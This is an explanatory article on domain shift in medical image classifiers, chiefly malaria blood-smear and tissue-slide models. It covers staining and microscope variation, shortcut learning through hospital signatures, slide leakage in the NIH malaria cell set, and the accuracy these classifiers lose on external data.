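# Domain shift between hospitals and microscopes in medical image classification, and the reliability of domain-generalisation methods

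## What is domain shift, and what counts as a domain in medical imaging?

Domain shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is later used on. In medical imaging, it usually occurs when the new images come from a different place. For example, a laboratory trains a program to recognise malaria parasites in photographs of blood from one hospital. A second hospital, with its own stain, microscope, camera and patients, runs the program on its own photographs and gets more wrong answers. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. The same problem affects programs that look for tumours in tissue slides or pneumonia in chest X-rays.

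### How a classifier learns and how researchers test it

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns a score for each possible label y, here "infected" or "uninfected". Most current ones are neural networks, which have a very large number of adjustable values, or parameters. Training changes the parameters so as to make the average error over n labelled examples small:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

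The loss ℓ measures how far a prediction is from its label. The empirical risk is the average loss over the training images, and empirical risk minimisation (ERM) trains a model to minimise it. ERM is ordinary training, which pools all the images and ignores which hospital each came from. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) uses ERM as the baseline for more elaborate methods.

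Developers divide their labelled images into a training set, used to fit the model's parameters, a validation set, used to guide choices such as when to stop training, and a test set, held back until the end. The published accuracy comes from the test set. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe two ways that figure misleads. Teams reuse the same test set over many rounds of development, so information about it leaks into the model. The test images also tend to resemble the training images, whereas the images a clinic takes later may not. Those later images arrive without correct labels, so the clinic cannot easily check how well the model is doing.

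One stricter test uses a slide-disjoint split, in which no slide or patient contributes images to both the training set and the test set. Another is external validation, which tests the finished model on data from a site that contributed nothing to its training or tuning.

### Blood smears and tissue slides

Microscopy remains the "gold standard" for laboratory confirmation of malaria, according to *Malaria Diagnosis (U.S.)*, guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Technicians prepare the blood as a thin or thick smear. For a thin smear, they spread a drop into a fine film with a second glass slide, dry it and fix it in methanol, so the red cells keep their shape and any parasites are visible inside them. They stain a thick smear without fixing it, so the red cells burst, leaving the parasites and white cells from a much larger volume of blood in each field of view.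 The usual stain for both is Giemsa, a mixture of dyes that colours a parasite's nucleus reddish purple and its body blue. Technicians use thick smears mainly to find parasites and thin ones to identify the species.

Most published malaria classifiers work on thin smears, where software can crop each red cell into its own image. In *Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for malaria diagnosis*, Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning (2022) object that using thin smears conflicts with clinical practice. Their group at Global Health Labs has spent a decade building and field-testing automated malaria readers.

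The larger benchmarks use tissue slides. A pathology laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue and stains it with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. A scanner converts the slide into a large digital image, which researchers divide into small patches. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes a tumour-detection dataset, Camelyon17, with 455,954 patches from five hospitals.

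### The NIH malaria cell set

Much of the malaria work relies on one public collection, which Rajaraman, Antani and colleagues (2018), in *Pre-trained convolutional neural networks as feature extractors toward improved malaria parasite detection*, introduced from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The thin smears came from 150 patients infected with *Plasmodium falciparum*, the species most likely to kill, and 50 healthy people at Chittagong Medical College Hospital in Bangladesh. A smartphone attached to an ordinary light microscope photographed them, and an expert slide reader in Bangkok marked the images. Software then outlined the red cells and cut them out, giving 27,558 pictures: 13,779 with parasites and 13,779 without. (*Analyzing Malaria Disease Using Effective Deep Learning Approach* counts 201 patients, 151 of them infected; the figures of 150 and 50 come from the people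 who made the set.)

The negative images include stain specks and other impurities, which makes the task harder. According to *ROENet*, a later paper on the same images, cells that an expert didn't mark count as uninfected, so any infected cell the expert missed is mislabelled.

Rajaraman's team divided the cells by patient into five groups and tested on each group in turn. In *Performance evaluation of deep neural ensembles toward malaria parasite detection*, Rajaraman, Jaeger and Antani (2019) note that earlier malaria studies had often split the cells at random. A random split can put cells from the same smear in both the training and test sets, and the model may score higher because it was trained on that patient's stain. Since its cells can be divided by patient, the NIH set can support a slide-disjoint test, but not external validation by itself, because all its cells come from one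 hospital and one parasite species.

### What counts as a domain

A domain is a source of images with its own joint distribution p(x, y), which describes how often different images x and labels y occur and how they are related. Domain shift means that the joint distribution differs between the source domains, which are used for training, and the target domain, where the model will be used.

This definition doesn't specify how large a domain is. *DIVA* (Ilse, Tomczak and colleagues, 2019) treats each patient in the malaria set as a domain, because staining, scanning and preservation can vary between samples. Koh and colleagues treat each hospital as a domain. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) treats each chest X-ray or brain-scan dataset as a domain, but its domains for the eye are two imaging techniques applied to the same people. Treating each patient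 as a domain has precedent, since *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues, 2023) traces the formal problem of domain generalisation back to work on cell classifiers that did poorly on new patients.

The choice of what counts as a domain affects what a result means. "Works on an unseen domain" may mean that a model worked on one more patient in Chittagong, whose smear went through the same laboratory and was photographed with the same kind of camera, or that it worked at a hospital in another country. The second claim is much stronger, even though the mathematics is identical.

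### Three ways for domains to differ

Probability theory allows two ways of factoring the joint distribution:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

Each factor can change from one site to the next.

Covariate shift, in the strict sense used in *Adaptive Domain Generalization for Digital Pathology Images* (2023), is a change in the distribution of images, p(x), while p(y | x), the probability of a label such as infection given the image, stays the same. For example, if a clinic mixes its Giemsa stain a little stronger, every cell comes out darker, but the infected cells are still infected. Castro and colleagues call it "acquisition shift" when scanners and protocols cause the change. Delahunt and colleagues report that clinics use different stain variants (Giemsa, Field and JSB) and that even clinics with nominally the same protocol can differ substantially.

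**The class proportions change.** In prevalence shift, the class proportions p(y) differ between sites, but infected cells look the same everywhere, so p(x | y) stays the same. Half of the NIH pictures show infected cells, a higher proportion than in any patient's blood. Suppose a model trained on this balanced set gives a cell a 90% probability of infection, or odds of 9 to 1. In blood where one red cell in 50,000 carries a parasite, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by roughly 1/50,000, so the probability for the same picture falls to about 1 in 5,600. This is the easiest of the three shifts to correct. A clinic that knows its true proportions can adjust the scores, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends reweighting or recalibration of this kind.

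**The relation between image and label changes.** One cause is a different labelling rule, which alters p(y | x) directly. Young parasites form rings, with a round nucleus and a crescent of cytoplasm. Delahunt and colleagues note that the cytoplasm is often no longer visible after drug treatment, and that in a thick smear the remaining dark dot looks much like a common speck of debris. Two careful laboratories could label that dot differently, and a model trained on one laboratory's labels would then be wrong according to the other's.

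A new parasite species causes a related problem by changing p(x | y), what "infected" looks like. The later stages of *P. falciparum* leave the circulating blood, so mainly rings remain there. *An Empirical Evaluation of Convolutional Networks for Malaria Diagnosis* accordingly describes the parasites in the infected NIH cells as ring-shaped. Blood from a *P. vivax* patient also contains large late-stage forms, and a model trained on the NIH set has had no examples of these. Castro and colleagues see no remedy for this problem or for a changed labelling rule without strong assumptions about what changed. For a changed labelling rule, they suggest having people recalibrate or redo the labels.

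These terms are used more loosely than the paragraphs above suggest. Jahanifar and colleagues call any difference in p(x) covariate shift, even if other things change too, so a new species also counts. They also concede that the categories are an abstraction. In practice, data from a second hospital will probably differ in stain, case mix and annotator at once.

### What a method may use from the new site

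Methods for handling domain shift differ first of all in what they require from the target site. The table follows the comparisons in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz and in *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020).

| Approach | Data from the target site | Labelled source images |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | None | Needed, usually from several domains |
| Domain adaptation | Unlabelled images, during training | Needed |
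| Fine-tuning | Some labelled images | Not needed once a trained model exists |
| Test-time adaptation | The unlabelled images awaiting diagnosis | Not needed once a trained model exists |

Definitions vary slightly, and Jahanifar and colleagues' definition of domain adaptation allows labelled target images as well as unlabelled ones. Semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, has no row in the table because its unlabelled images may come from either the source or the target domain.

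The approach in the bottom row looks the most attractive for a small clinic because it needs no expert time or images collected in advance, but it is risky. *Tent* adjusts a model during use to make its predictions more confident, and on one hard digit-recognition task this raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) compared twenty methods in medical segmentation, where a program outlines structures in an image. No family of methods was best in all conditions, and several methods got markedly worse under large shifts between centres or devices.

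Choosing between models can also use target data without anyone counting it. Training produces many candidate models, and a researcher who picks the one that scores best on labelled target images has used those labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this oracle selection and do not accept it as a valid way to benchmark domain generalisation. Xiong and colleagues trained over 80,000 models for domain adaptation and found that a good one usually existed. Selection without target labels fell an average of 6.4 percentage points short of it, even when they picked the best selection rule for each of eleven scenarios in hindsight.

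### Sensitivity, specificity and rare parasites

The best-known of the networks that Rajaraman's team tested, ResNet-50, called 94.7% of infected cells infected and 97.2% of uninfected cells uninfected in its better configuration. For 1,000 cells of each kind, those rates give this confusion matrix:

| | Truly infected | Truly uninfected |
|---|---|---|
| Called infected | 947 | 28 |
| Called uninfected | 53 | 972 |

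Sensitivity is the share of infected cells that the model calls positive, 947 of 1,000. Specificity is the share of uninfected cells that it calls negative, 972 of 1,000. The positive predictive value is the share of positive calls that are correct, 947 of 975, or 97%. The negative predictive value is the share of negative calls that are correct, 972 of 1,025, or about 95%.

All four figures depend on the decision threshold, the score above which the model classifies a cell as infected. Lowering the threshold detects more infected cells but also raises more false alarms. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random infected cell scores higher than a random uninfected one, and here it was 0.991. If a domain shift such as a darker stain raised every score by the same amount, the ranking of the cells and therefore the AUC would stay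 the same, but the old threshold would flag far more healthy cells.

Predictive values also depend on prevalence, and in malaria infected cells are so rare that even a small error rate produces mostly false alarms. Delahunt and colleagues derive from World Health Organization criteria that a useful test must detect about 100 parasites per microlitre of blood. A microlitre holds some 5 million red cells, so there are about 50,000 uninfected cells for each parasite. A specificity of 97.2% then yields 1,400 false alarms per parasite, and the positive predictive value drops from 97% to below 0.1%. By their calculation, even a classifier with an AUC of 0.999 could produce 50 false alarms per parasite at this concentration.

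### Cells, images and patients

Most published accuracies are measured per cell, but clinicians treat patients. Delahunt and colleagues show how much per-parasite and per-patient results can differ, using an example of four infected patients, one with 50,000 parasites per microlitre and three with 300 each. An algorithm that finds every parasite in the first patient and none in the others has a sensitivity of 98% per parasite and 25% per patient. Such imbalance between patients is normal. *Deep Learning for Smartphone-Based Malaria Parasite Detection in Thick Blood Smears* describes a thick-smear collection from the same Chittagong hospital in which one patient's images contain 8 parasites and another's contain 3,130.

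Results per image (one photographed field of view) fall in between, and they can be converted into results per patient only if someone recorded which images came from the same patient. *A hybrid machine learning approach for automated malaria diagnosis* reports results only per image because it lacks patient records, although several of its 15,938 images may come from the same person.

Chance also affects whether a sample contains any parasites. At 100 parasites per microlitre, 50,000 red cells contain one parasite on average, but by the Poisson distribution about 37% of such samples contain none, so no classifier can find a parasite in them. Delahunt and colleagues therefore want at least 250,000 red cells examined.

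To get from cells to a patient, a program typically counts the objects it has called parasites and declares the patient infected if the count per microlitre exceeds a second threshold, T. Healthy patients also produce false alarms, with mean μ(F) and standard deviation σ(F) across patients. If the false-alarm counts follow a bell curve, then T = μ(F) + 1.65σ(F) gives a specificity of 95% per patient. The hard case is an infected patient with an unusually clean smear, who contributes only μ(F) − 1.65σ(F) false alarms, so that detected parasites have to make up the difference. With an average sensitivity per parasite of μ(S), the lowest density the program can reliably detect is

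L = 3.3σ(F) / μ(S)

The mean number of false alarms cancels out, so L depends on how much that number varies from patient to patient. With a standard deviation of 30 per microlitre and a sensitivity of 0.9, L is 110 parasites per microlitre, which narrowly misses the requirement. Delahunt and colleagues warn that clinics can differ widely in their false alarms and may each need their own T. At a clinic where the standard deviation was twice as large, L for the same classifier would be 220 parasites per microlitre, even with a retuned threshold.

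## How do stains, microscopes and hospitals change what a classifier sees?

A classifier receives an image as numbers, usually three per pixel, for the brightness of red, green and blue light. Disease affects those numbers, and so does every step between the patient and the image file. Laboratories differ at each step, and ordinary training does nothing to separate differences caused by disease from those caused by these steps.

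### From a drop of blood to an image file

Blood smears can differ even before they are stained. In *Towards harmonization of microscopy methods for malaria clinical research studies*, Dhorda, Ba and colleagues (2020) advise against using heparin to keep blood from clotting in the tube, because it can tint the background of the smear blue. For thick smears, they suggest a measured volume, such as 6 microlitres spread over a circle 12 mm across, but the thickness still varies, especially at the edges. Thin smears are harder to standardise because the right volume depends on how viscous the blood is, and technicians need practice to get a single layer of cells. Dhorda and colleagues also cite reports that 30–90% of parasites wash off a thick smear during staining, which leaves fewer to find.

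Stain concentration and staining time vary too. Dhorda and colleagues describe a slow method, with 3–5% Giemsa for 45–60 minutes, and a fast one, with 10% Giemsa for 10–20 minutes. *Malaria diagnosis in a malaria non-endemic high-resource country* reports concentrations from 2% to 12.5% and times from 5 to 50 minutes across 38 Dutch laboratories. Laboratories with weaker solutions tended to stain for longer, which probably offsets part of the difference.

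The acidity of the stain changes a smear's colours, not just their strength. Fong Amaris, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Image features for quality analysis of thick blood smears*, photographed 42 smears in Colombia under one microscope with fixed lighting. A good smear has a pale blue background. An acidic solution, too little time in the stain or too thin a smear can each turn the background pink, which may make a parasite's nucleus look very similar to a round speck of debris. The distribution of background hues was enough to separate good smears from bad with over 97% accuracy. Guillon, Biga and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Field-Ready AI-based Malaria Diagnosis*, suspect that stain marks caused the drop in their malaria detector's specificity at one of five sites.

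Staining also varies from day to day. *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* cites an experiment by Gray and colleagues, who stained the same tissue repeatedly. The ratio of haematoxylin to eosin differed by an average of 0.47% between slides stained on the same day and 8.32% between slides stained on different days. *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project* lists ageing solutions, temperature and section thickness among the causes of variation, and adds that individual pathologists may prefer more of one dye. Some laboratories stain cervical smears to the desired strength, while others overstain them and then remove the excess with acid. According to *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology*, the two procedures give different colours.

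Next comes the microscope. The objective, the lens nearest the slide, limits how much detail the image can contain. Its numerical aperture is NA = n sin θ, where n is the refractive index of the air or oil between lens and slide, and θ is half the angle of the cone of light that the lens collects. Two points blur together if they are closer than about

d = λ / (2 NA)

where λ is the wavelength of the light. For green light of 550 nanometres, the oil-immersion lens in the Colombian study (NA 1.25) resolves about 0.22 micrometres. A dry lens with an NA of 0.65 resolves about 0.42, which could blur the thin ring of a young parasite. Lighting also varies with the type of lamp, any coloured filter in front of it and the position of the condenser, the lens that focuses light on the slide. Fong Amaris and colleagues had to fix all of these to keep the colours comparable.

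The camera then alters the image further. A phone usually estimates the colour of the lighting and rescales the three colour channels to compensate (white balance), applies a curve that brightens dark tones, sharpens edges and saves the result as a JPEG, which discards fine detail. This processing differs between phone models, and automatic settings can change between two photographs of the same slide. In *Assessing Generalization Capabilities of Malaria Diagnostic Models from Thin Blood Smears*, Guillon, Biga and colleagues (2024) list lighting, objectives, phones and camera settings as possible reasons for differences between sites, but they did not test them separately. Public datasets rarely allow such tests. In *MORPHA*, Igwezeke (2026) uses the NIH cells alongside 2,747 images from Uganda, which health workers or researchers took with a phone held over the eyepiece. The Ugandan images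 show whole fields, mostly of thick smears, so they differ from the NIH cells in preparation, framing and camera all at once.

### The optical-density model of stain

A simple model explains much of the variation in colour. In an ordinary light microscope, a lamp shines through the slide and the dyes absorb part of the light. Let I₀ be the intensity that reaches the camera through clear glass, and I the intensity through stained tissue. The optical density is

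OD = −log₁₀(I / I₀)

At an OD of 1, a tenth of the light gets through, and at an OD of 2, a hundredth. The logarithm is useful because densities add. By the Beer–Lambert law, each dye contributes in proportion to its amount, so for two dyes and three colour channels

OD = W c

The vector c lists the amounts of haematoxylin and eosin at one pixel. The stain matrix W specifies how strongly one unit of each dye absorbs red, green and blue light.

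Suppose laboratories A and B buy different formulations of haematoxylin but the same eosin. These values for W are invented for illustration:

| Absorption per unit of dye | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haematoxylin, laboratory A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Haematoxylin, laboratory B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Eosin, both laboratories | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Take one pixel in a cell nucleus that has absorbed 0.8 units of haematoxylin and 0.3 of eosin. In laboratory A, its density in the red channel is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.51. If clear glass has a value of 255, the red value of the pixel is 255 × 10^(−0.51), or about 79. The same calculation for the other channels, and for laboratory B, gives:

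| | OD (red, green, blue) | Pixel value (red, green, blue) |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 0.51, 0.83, 0.30 | 79, 38, 128 |
| Laboratory B | 0.43, 0.83, 0.46 | 95, 38, 88 |
| Laboratory A, more haematoxylin (1.0 units) | 0.63, 0.97, 0.36 | 60, 27, 111 |

The nucleus is bluish purple in laboratory A and reddish purple in B, although the tissue and the amounts of dye are identical. A network trained in A might learn that nuclei have more blue than red, a rule that fails in B. Longer staining in A makes the pixel darker but leaves it bluish. Staining time fits the model well. *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology* reports that the dye taken up by a test film rose almost linearly with time (r = 0.99).

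Software can also run the model backwards to estimate the amounts of dye from a pixel, but it needs the right matrix. If it applies A's matrix to the pixel from B, the best least-squares fit is 0.73 units of haematoxylin and 0.39 of eosin, which overestimates the eosin by about 30%. Stain normalisation, which recolours images towards a reference stain, often starts by estimating W for each slide to avoid this error. A change in the lamp can also cause errors: if the light dims by 20% and the software keeps the old value of I₀, the optical density it calculates is 0.1 too high in every channel.

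In practice, the estimated W reflects the scanner as well as the dyes. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* estimated stain vectors, the columns of W, for sarcoma slides from several staining institutions and three makes of scanner. The vectors grouped more by scanner than by institution. Those from Aperio scanners were close together, while those from 3DHistech scanners were widely scattered. A new scanner could therefore change a hospital's images even if its staining stayed the same.

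The model suits malaria smears, which are stained with Giemsa, less well. Giemsa contains the dyes azure B and eosin Y, and *DNA Comet Giemsa Staining for Conventional Bright-Field Microscopy* describes how they combine on DNA into a purple complex that azure B alone doesn't produce. Two columns, one for each dye, can't represent that colour properly. Phone images also fit the model poorly because the phone's brightness curve makes pixel values disproportionate to the light, so their logarithm is not a true optical density.

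Pathologists adjust to most of these colour changes without effort, but simple software may not. *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* describes a program that sorted H&E slides into nuclei, cytoplasm, red cells and background. After colour correction, the share it classified correctly rose from 62% to 97% for cytoplasm and from 71% to 83% for nuclei.

### The same kinds of cell, months later

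Images from different hospitals also differ in patients and labels, so comparing them can't show how much equipment and preparation alone reduce a classifier's accuracy. *The Cells Out of Sample (COOS) dataset and benchmarks* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2019) came closer to isolating that effect by using mouse cells grown in the laboratory. Each cell carried one of seven fluorescent proteins, which light up different parts of the cell, and the classifier had to name the protein. The cells grew in small wells on plastic plates, and the team repeated the experiments over two years.

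The COOS-7 dataset has 132,209 images. Lu and colleagues trained classifiers on 41,456 of them and divided the rest into four test sets, each less similar to the training data than the last. The table gives error rates, averaged over the seven classes, for a neural network and for a simpler classifier (logistic regression on texture measurements).

| Test set | What differs from training | Neural network | Texture classifier |
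|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: random images from the same plates | 1.2% | 6.8% |
| 2 | Other wells on the same plates | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| 3 | Other plates, on later days | 7.4% | 12.0% |
| 4 | Another plate, day, microscope and institution | 5.4% | 12.1% |

The network made about six times as many errors on later plates as on the random test set, although the classes and the labelling method stayed the same. Lu and colleagues say the classes remained visibly distinct in all the test sets.

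COOS-7 doesn't isolate the effect of the microscope, because the institution and the day changed along with the instrument, and the second microscope was the same model as the first, with the same type of objective. The network did better on the fourth set, from another laboratory, than on the third, from another day at the original one, so the change of day hurt its performance at least as much as the change of laboratory. Another classifier, which compared each cell's texture with its nearest neighbours in the training set, did worse on the fourth set, with an error rate of 25.6% compared with 17.6% on the third.

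The average also hid differences between classes. On the fourth set, the neural network recognised six of the seven classes with a sensitivity above 97%, but its sensitivity for the early endosome (a small compartment that sorts material entering the cell) was 68.4%, down from 98.9% on the first set. The classifiers mostly confused the early endosome with one structure on the third set and a different one on the fourth, so a laboratory that had studied the errors on later days would not have known which errors to expect from the second microscope.

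### Shortcut learning

A new stain or camera can make familiar features hard for a network to recognise. It can also reveal shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no reliable connection to the disease.

Suppose a malaria collection contains infected smears from a hospital and healthy ones from a blood bank, and each site uses its own phone to photograph them. A network that can tell the phones apart will classify nearly every training image correctly without detecting a parasite. Empirical risk minimisation favours this shortcut because it minimises training error regardless of which features the network uses. A slide-disjoint split doesn't reveal the problem, since the infected and healthy smears in the test set were also photographed with different phones. The shortcut fails only when the network is used at a third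 clinic that photographs all its smears with the same phone.

A weaker link between site and disease can also affect a classifier. If a network can recognise the site, it can learn how common the disease is there and adjust its scores in line with Bayes' rule. This adjustment is correct within the training hospitals but has no basis elsewhere, where the network may still raise or lower scores because an image resembles those from one training hospital or the other.

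### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays. Of these, 112,120 came from the NIH Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels came from radiologists' reports, mostly through software that searched the text. By those labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

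The team trained the same type of network on the NIH images, on the Mount Sinai images and on both, keeping each patient's images together. Indiana served as the external test. The table shows the AUC for each combination:

| Trained on | NIH test images | Mount Sinai test images | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
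| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined test images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when Zech and colleagues tested it on each hospital separately. The combined score was higher because the model ranked Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. A rule that ignored the images and scored each patient by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861 on the combined set. At the rates above, the odds of pneumonia are about 43 times as high for a Mount Sinai image as for an NIH image.

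A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right were one clue, but most regions of an NIH image were enough by themselves. Even within Mount Sinai, a network separated the portable X-rays of ward patients from those of emergency patients without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates (41.1% and 32.8%). Training and testing at a single hospital therefore doesn't rule out shortcuts.

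To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% overall had pneumonia. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on test images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai (9.9% of its patients had pneumonia, against 0.1% at the other hospital), the AUC rose to 0.899 internally but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. With the imbalance reversed, it was 0.849 internally and 0.683 in Indiana.

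This is good evidence that an imbalance between hospitals inflates internal results. How much it harms a model elsewhere is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals for its results overlap. In the main experiment, the model trained on both hospitals had the highest Indiana AUC of the three, so adding a hospital may have helped, even though the internal AUC of 0.931 was misleading. Some of the difference in pneumonia rates may also come from labelling, since the Mount Sinai software counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

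### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of more than 20,000 digital slides from many hospitals. Researchers have used TCGA to predict mutations, survival and other characteristics directly from H&E slides, often without checking the results on outside data.

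Howard and colleagues trained networks to identify the hospital that had submitted a slide. Across six types of cancer, the average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. A network that received clinical facts about the patients instead of slides averaged 0.623, so differences between the patients explained little of the networks' performance. Stain normalisation made the hospitals harder to recognise, but the average AUC stayed above 0.850 for every cancer and every normalisation technique.

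Howard and colleagues then measured how much the signatures inflated other results. Standard cross-validation divides patients into groups, or folds, and tests the model on each in turn. Slides from one hospital usually end up in every fold. They compared this with preserved-site cross-validation, which puts all of a hospital's slides into the same fold, so that every test slide comes from a hospital that was not in the training data. They used an optimisation program to group the hospitals so that each fold had a similar share of patients with the characteristic in question.

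The AUC fell by an average of 0.069 across 58 characteristics when training and testing used separate hospitals. Of the 56 characteristics that had appeared predictable under standard cross-validation, 20 were no longer detectably so. The largest losses included characteristics with little obvious effect on how tissue looks. For genetic ancestry in breast cancer patients, the AUC fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is close to guessing. The AUC changed little for characteristics that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as tumour grade.

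A drop of this kind may occur because the model lost a shortcut, or because it learned the right features but failed to recognise them in an unfamiliar stain. In the worst cases, the pattern of losses suggests a lost shortcut, because an unfamiliar stain should also have made tumour grade much harder to predict, but it did not. Howard and colleagues add that the method can hide a real biological relationship that occurs at only one hospital.

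Howard and colleagues suspected that the signatures came mainly from staining, and tested this with slides from a single hospital. When they raised the hue, saturation and brightness of 23 slides by up to 5%, a network could distinguish them perfectly from 46 unaltered slides. Converting all the slides to greyscale only reduced the AUC to 0.934. The test shows that a network can use small colour differences, but not that colour accounts for the signatures in TCGA. They didn't test scanners or compression separately, but they mention other work in which JPEG quality strongly affected TCGA results.

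Later work found that networks pick up hospital signatures without being trained to do so. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023) tested whether features computed by two existing networks could identify which of more than 140 institutions each of 8,579 TCGA slides came from. Features from a network trained on everyday photographs gave 70% accuracy, and those from one trained to classify cancers in TCGA gave more than 86%. Some of this accuracy may reflect which cancers each institution contributed, but similar signatures also appear in newer foundation models. Malaria smears also carry site signatures. In the four-site study by Guillon and colleagues (2024), a network distinguished images from two sites with 95% accuracy, against 42% for a chance baseline.

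## How much accuracy do malaria classifiers lose on a new microscope or at a new hospital?

At new sites, malaria classifiers have lost from about 5 percentage points of accuracy to nearly all their ability to find parasites. The losses vary partly because sites differ in stain, optics and parasite species, and partly because studies measure accuracy differently. Splitting cells at random into training and test sets raises the accuracy measured at the original site, which makes the loss at a new site larger. A loss measured per cell can also differ greatly from one measured per image.

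### Slide leakage in the starting accuracy

Hou, He and colleagues (2026), in *MalariaNet*, measured how much a random split of the NIH cells inflates a classifier's accuracy. They designed a network with about 21,000 parameters, small enough for a microcontroller that costs less than $10, and compared it with seven others. They trained each network on a random split and on a slide-disjoint split, using the case number in the file names to keep each patient's cells together. They repeated both with three random seeds, which change the split and the network's starting values.

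| Network | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, slide-disjoint split | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.2% | 95.9% | −0.25 |
| MobileNetV2 | 96.9% | 96.5% | −0.39 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 97.2% | 96.8% | −0.47 |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 97.4% | 96.1% | −1.24 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 97.6% | 96.6% | −1.02 |
| Tiny-MobileNetV2 | 96.7% | 95.8% | −0.86 |
| SingleStream | 96.3% | 95.4% | −0.91 |
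| MalariaNet | 97.1% | 95.6% | −1.45 |

MalariaNet had the largest drop, 1.45 points, but its slide-disjoint results had a standard deviation of 1.0 point across seeds, so the drop alone proves little. Hou and colleagues rely instead on the fact that accuracy fell for all eight networks. They acknowledge that this is weaker evidence than eight separate confirmations, because the networks shared the same slides. They believe nobody had measured the effect on these cells before, although Rajaraman's team had tested on unseen patients in 2018.

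The uncertainty in these estimates matters as much as the drop in accuracy. Each slide-disjoint test set held 3,320 to 4,719 cells, and treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±0.6 points. But the cells came from only 30 slide groups, and when Hou and colleagues resampled whole slides instead of cells, the interval widened to between ±1.2 and ±3.3 points. Papers on the NIH set often rank classifiers by differences smaller than these margins.

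Random splits also exaggerated the benefit of each part of MalariaNet. Each part seemed to add 0.4 to 0.8 points of accuracy, but with a slide-disjoint split the contributions ranged from −0.08 to +0.24, well within the noise.

A variant of the network replaced the final layer with one that compares each cell's features with a learned prototype of each class. After training on a random split, the variant scored 70.8% on cells from another laboratory, against 63.8% for the original network. An earlier version of the paper presented this as an advance. After slide-disjoint training, the scores were 55.0% and 53.2%. The variant's advantage fell from 7.0 points to 1.8, with a standard deviation of more than 5 points, and it did worse than the original for one seed.

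Hou and colleagues call the original gain an artefact of leakage, but leakage can't be the whole explanation, because the outside cells shared no slides with the training set under either split. The number of slides probably matters too. A random split draws training cells from practically all 200 cases, so the three runs give similar results. A slide-disjoint split trains on a different set of about 140 cases for each seed, so comparing its runs shows how much the outside score depends on which patients are in the training set.

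Pooling images from several laboratories doesn't provide an external test either. In *Deep Learning-Based Malaria Parasite Image Classification on Real Microscopy Data*, Branda, Andriani and colleagues (2026) combined 92 images from a hospital in Chiavenna, Italy, with 210 from the public MP-IDB collection. Their best network identified the parasite species correctly 96.9% of the time. They cut each Chiavenna image into nine patches and kept those patches together when splitting the data, but they treated every MP-IDB image as independent. According to *MalariAI* (2026), the MP-IDB images come from only 17 patients, so some patients almost certainly appeared in both the training and test sets. Both laboratories also supplied training images, so the result doesn't show how accurate the network would be at a third. Branda and colleagues state that they did no external validation.

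### Cells from two other laboratories

Hou and colleagues tested MalariaNet on outside data by applying the networks trained with the slide-disjoint split, without adjustment, to cells from MP-IDB and from BBBC041, a collection of *P. vivax* images. From MP-IDB they used only the 104 fields showing *P. falciparum*, the species in the NIH set. These fields were photographed in a European laboratory.

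| Test cells | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, unseen slides | 95.6% | 93.9% | 97.4% | 0.988 |
| MP-IDB, *P. falciparum* | 79.5% | 74.0% | 82.7% | 0.865 |
| BBBC041, *P. vivax* | 53.2% | 96.4% | 18.0% | 0.768 |

On MP-IDB the network lost 16 points of accuracy and missed about a quarter of the infected cells. On BBBC041 it classified 82% of the uninfected cells as infected. Since 3,000 of the 5,452 BBBC041 cells were uninfected, labelling every cell uninfected would have given 55% accuracy, slightly higher than the network's.

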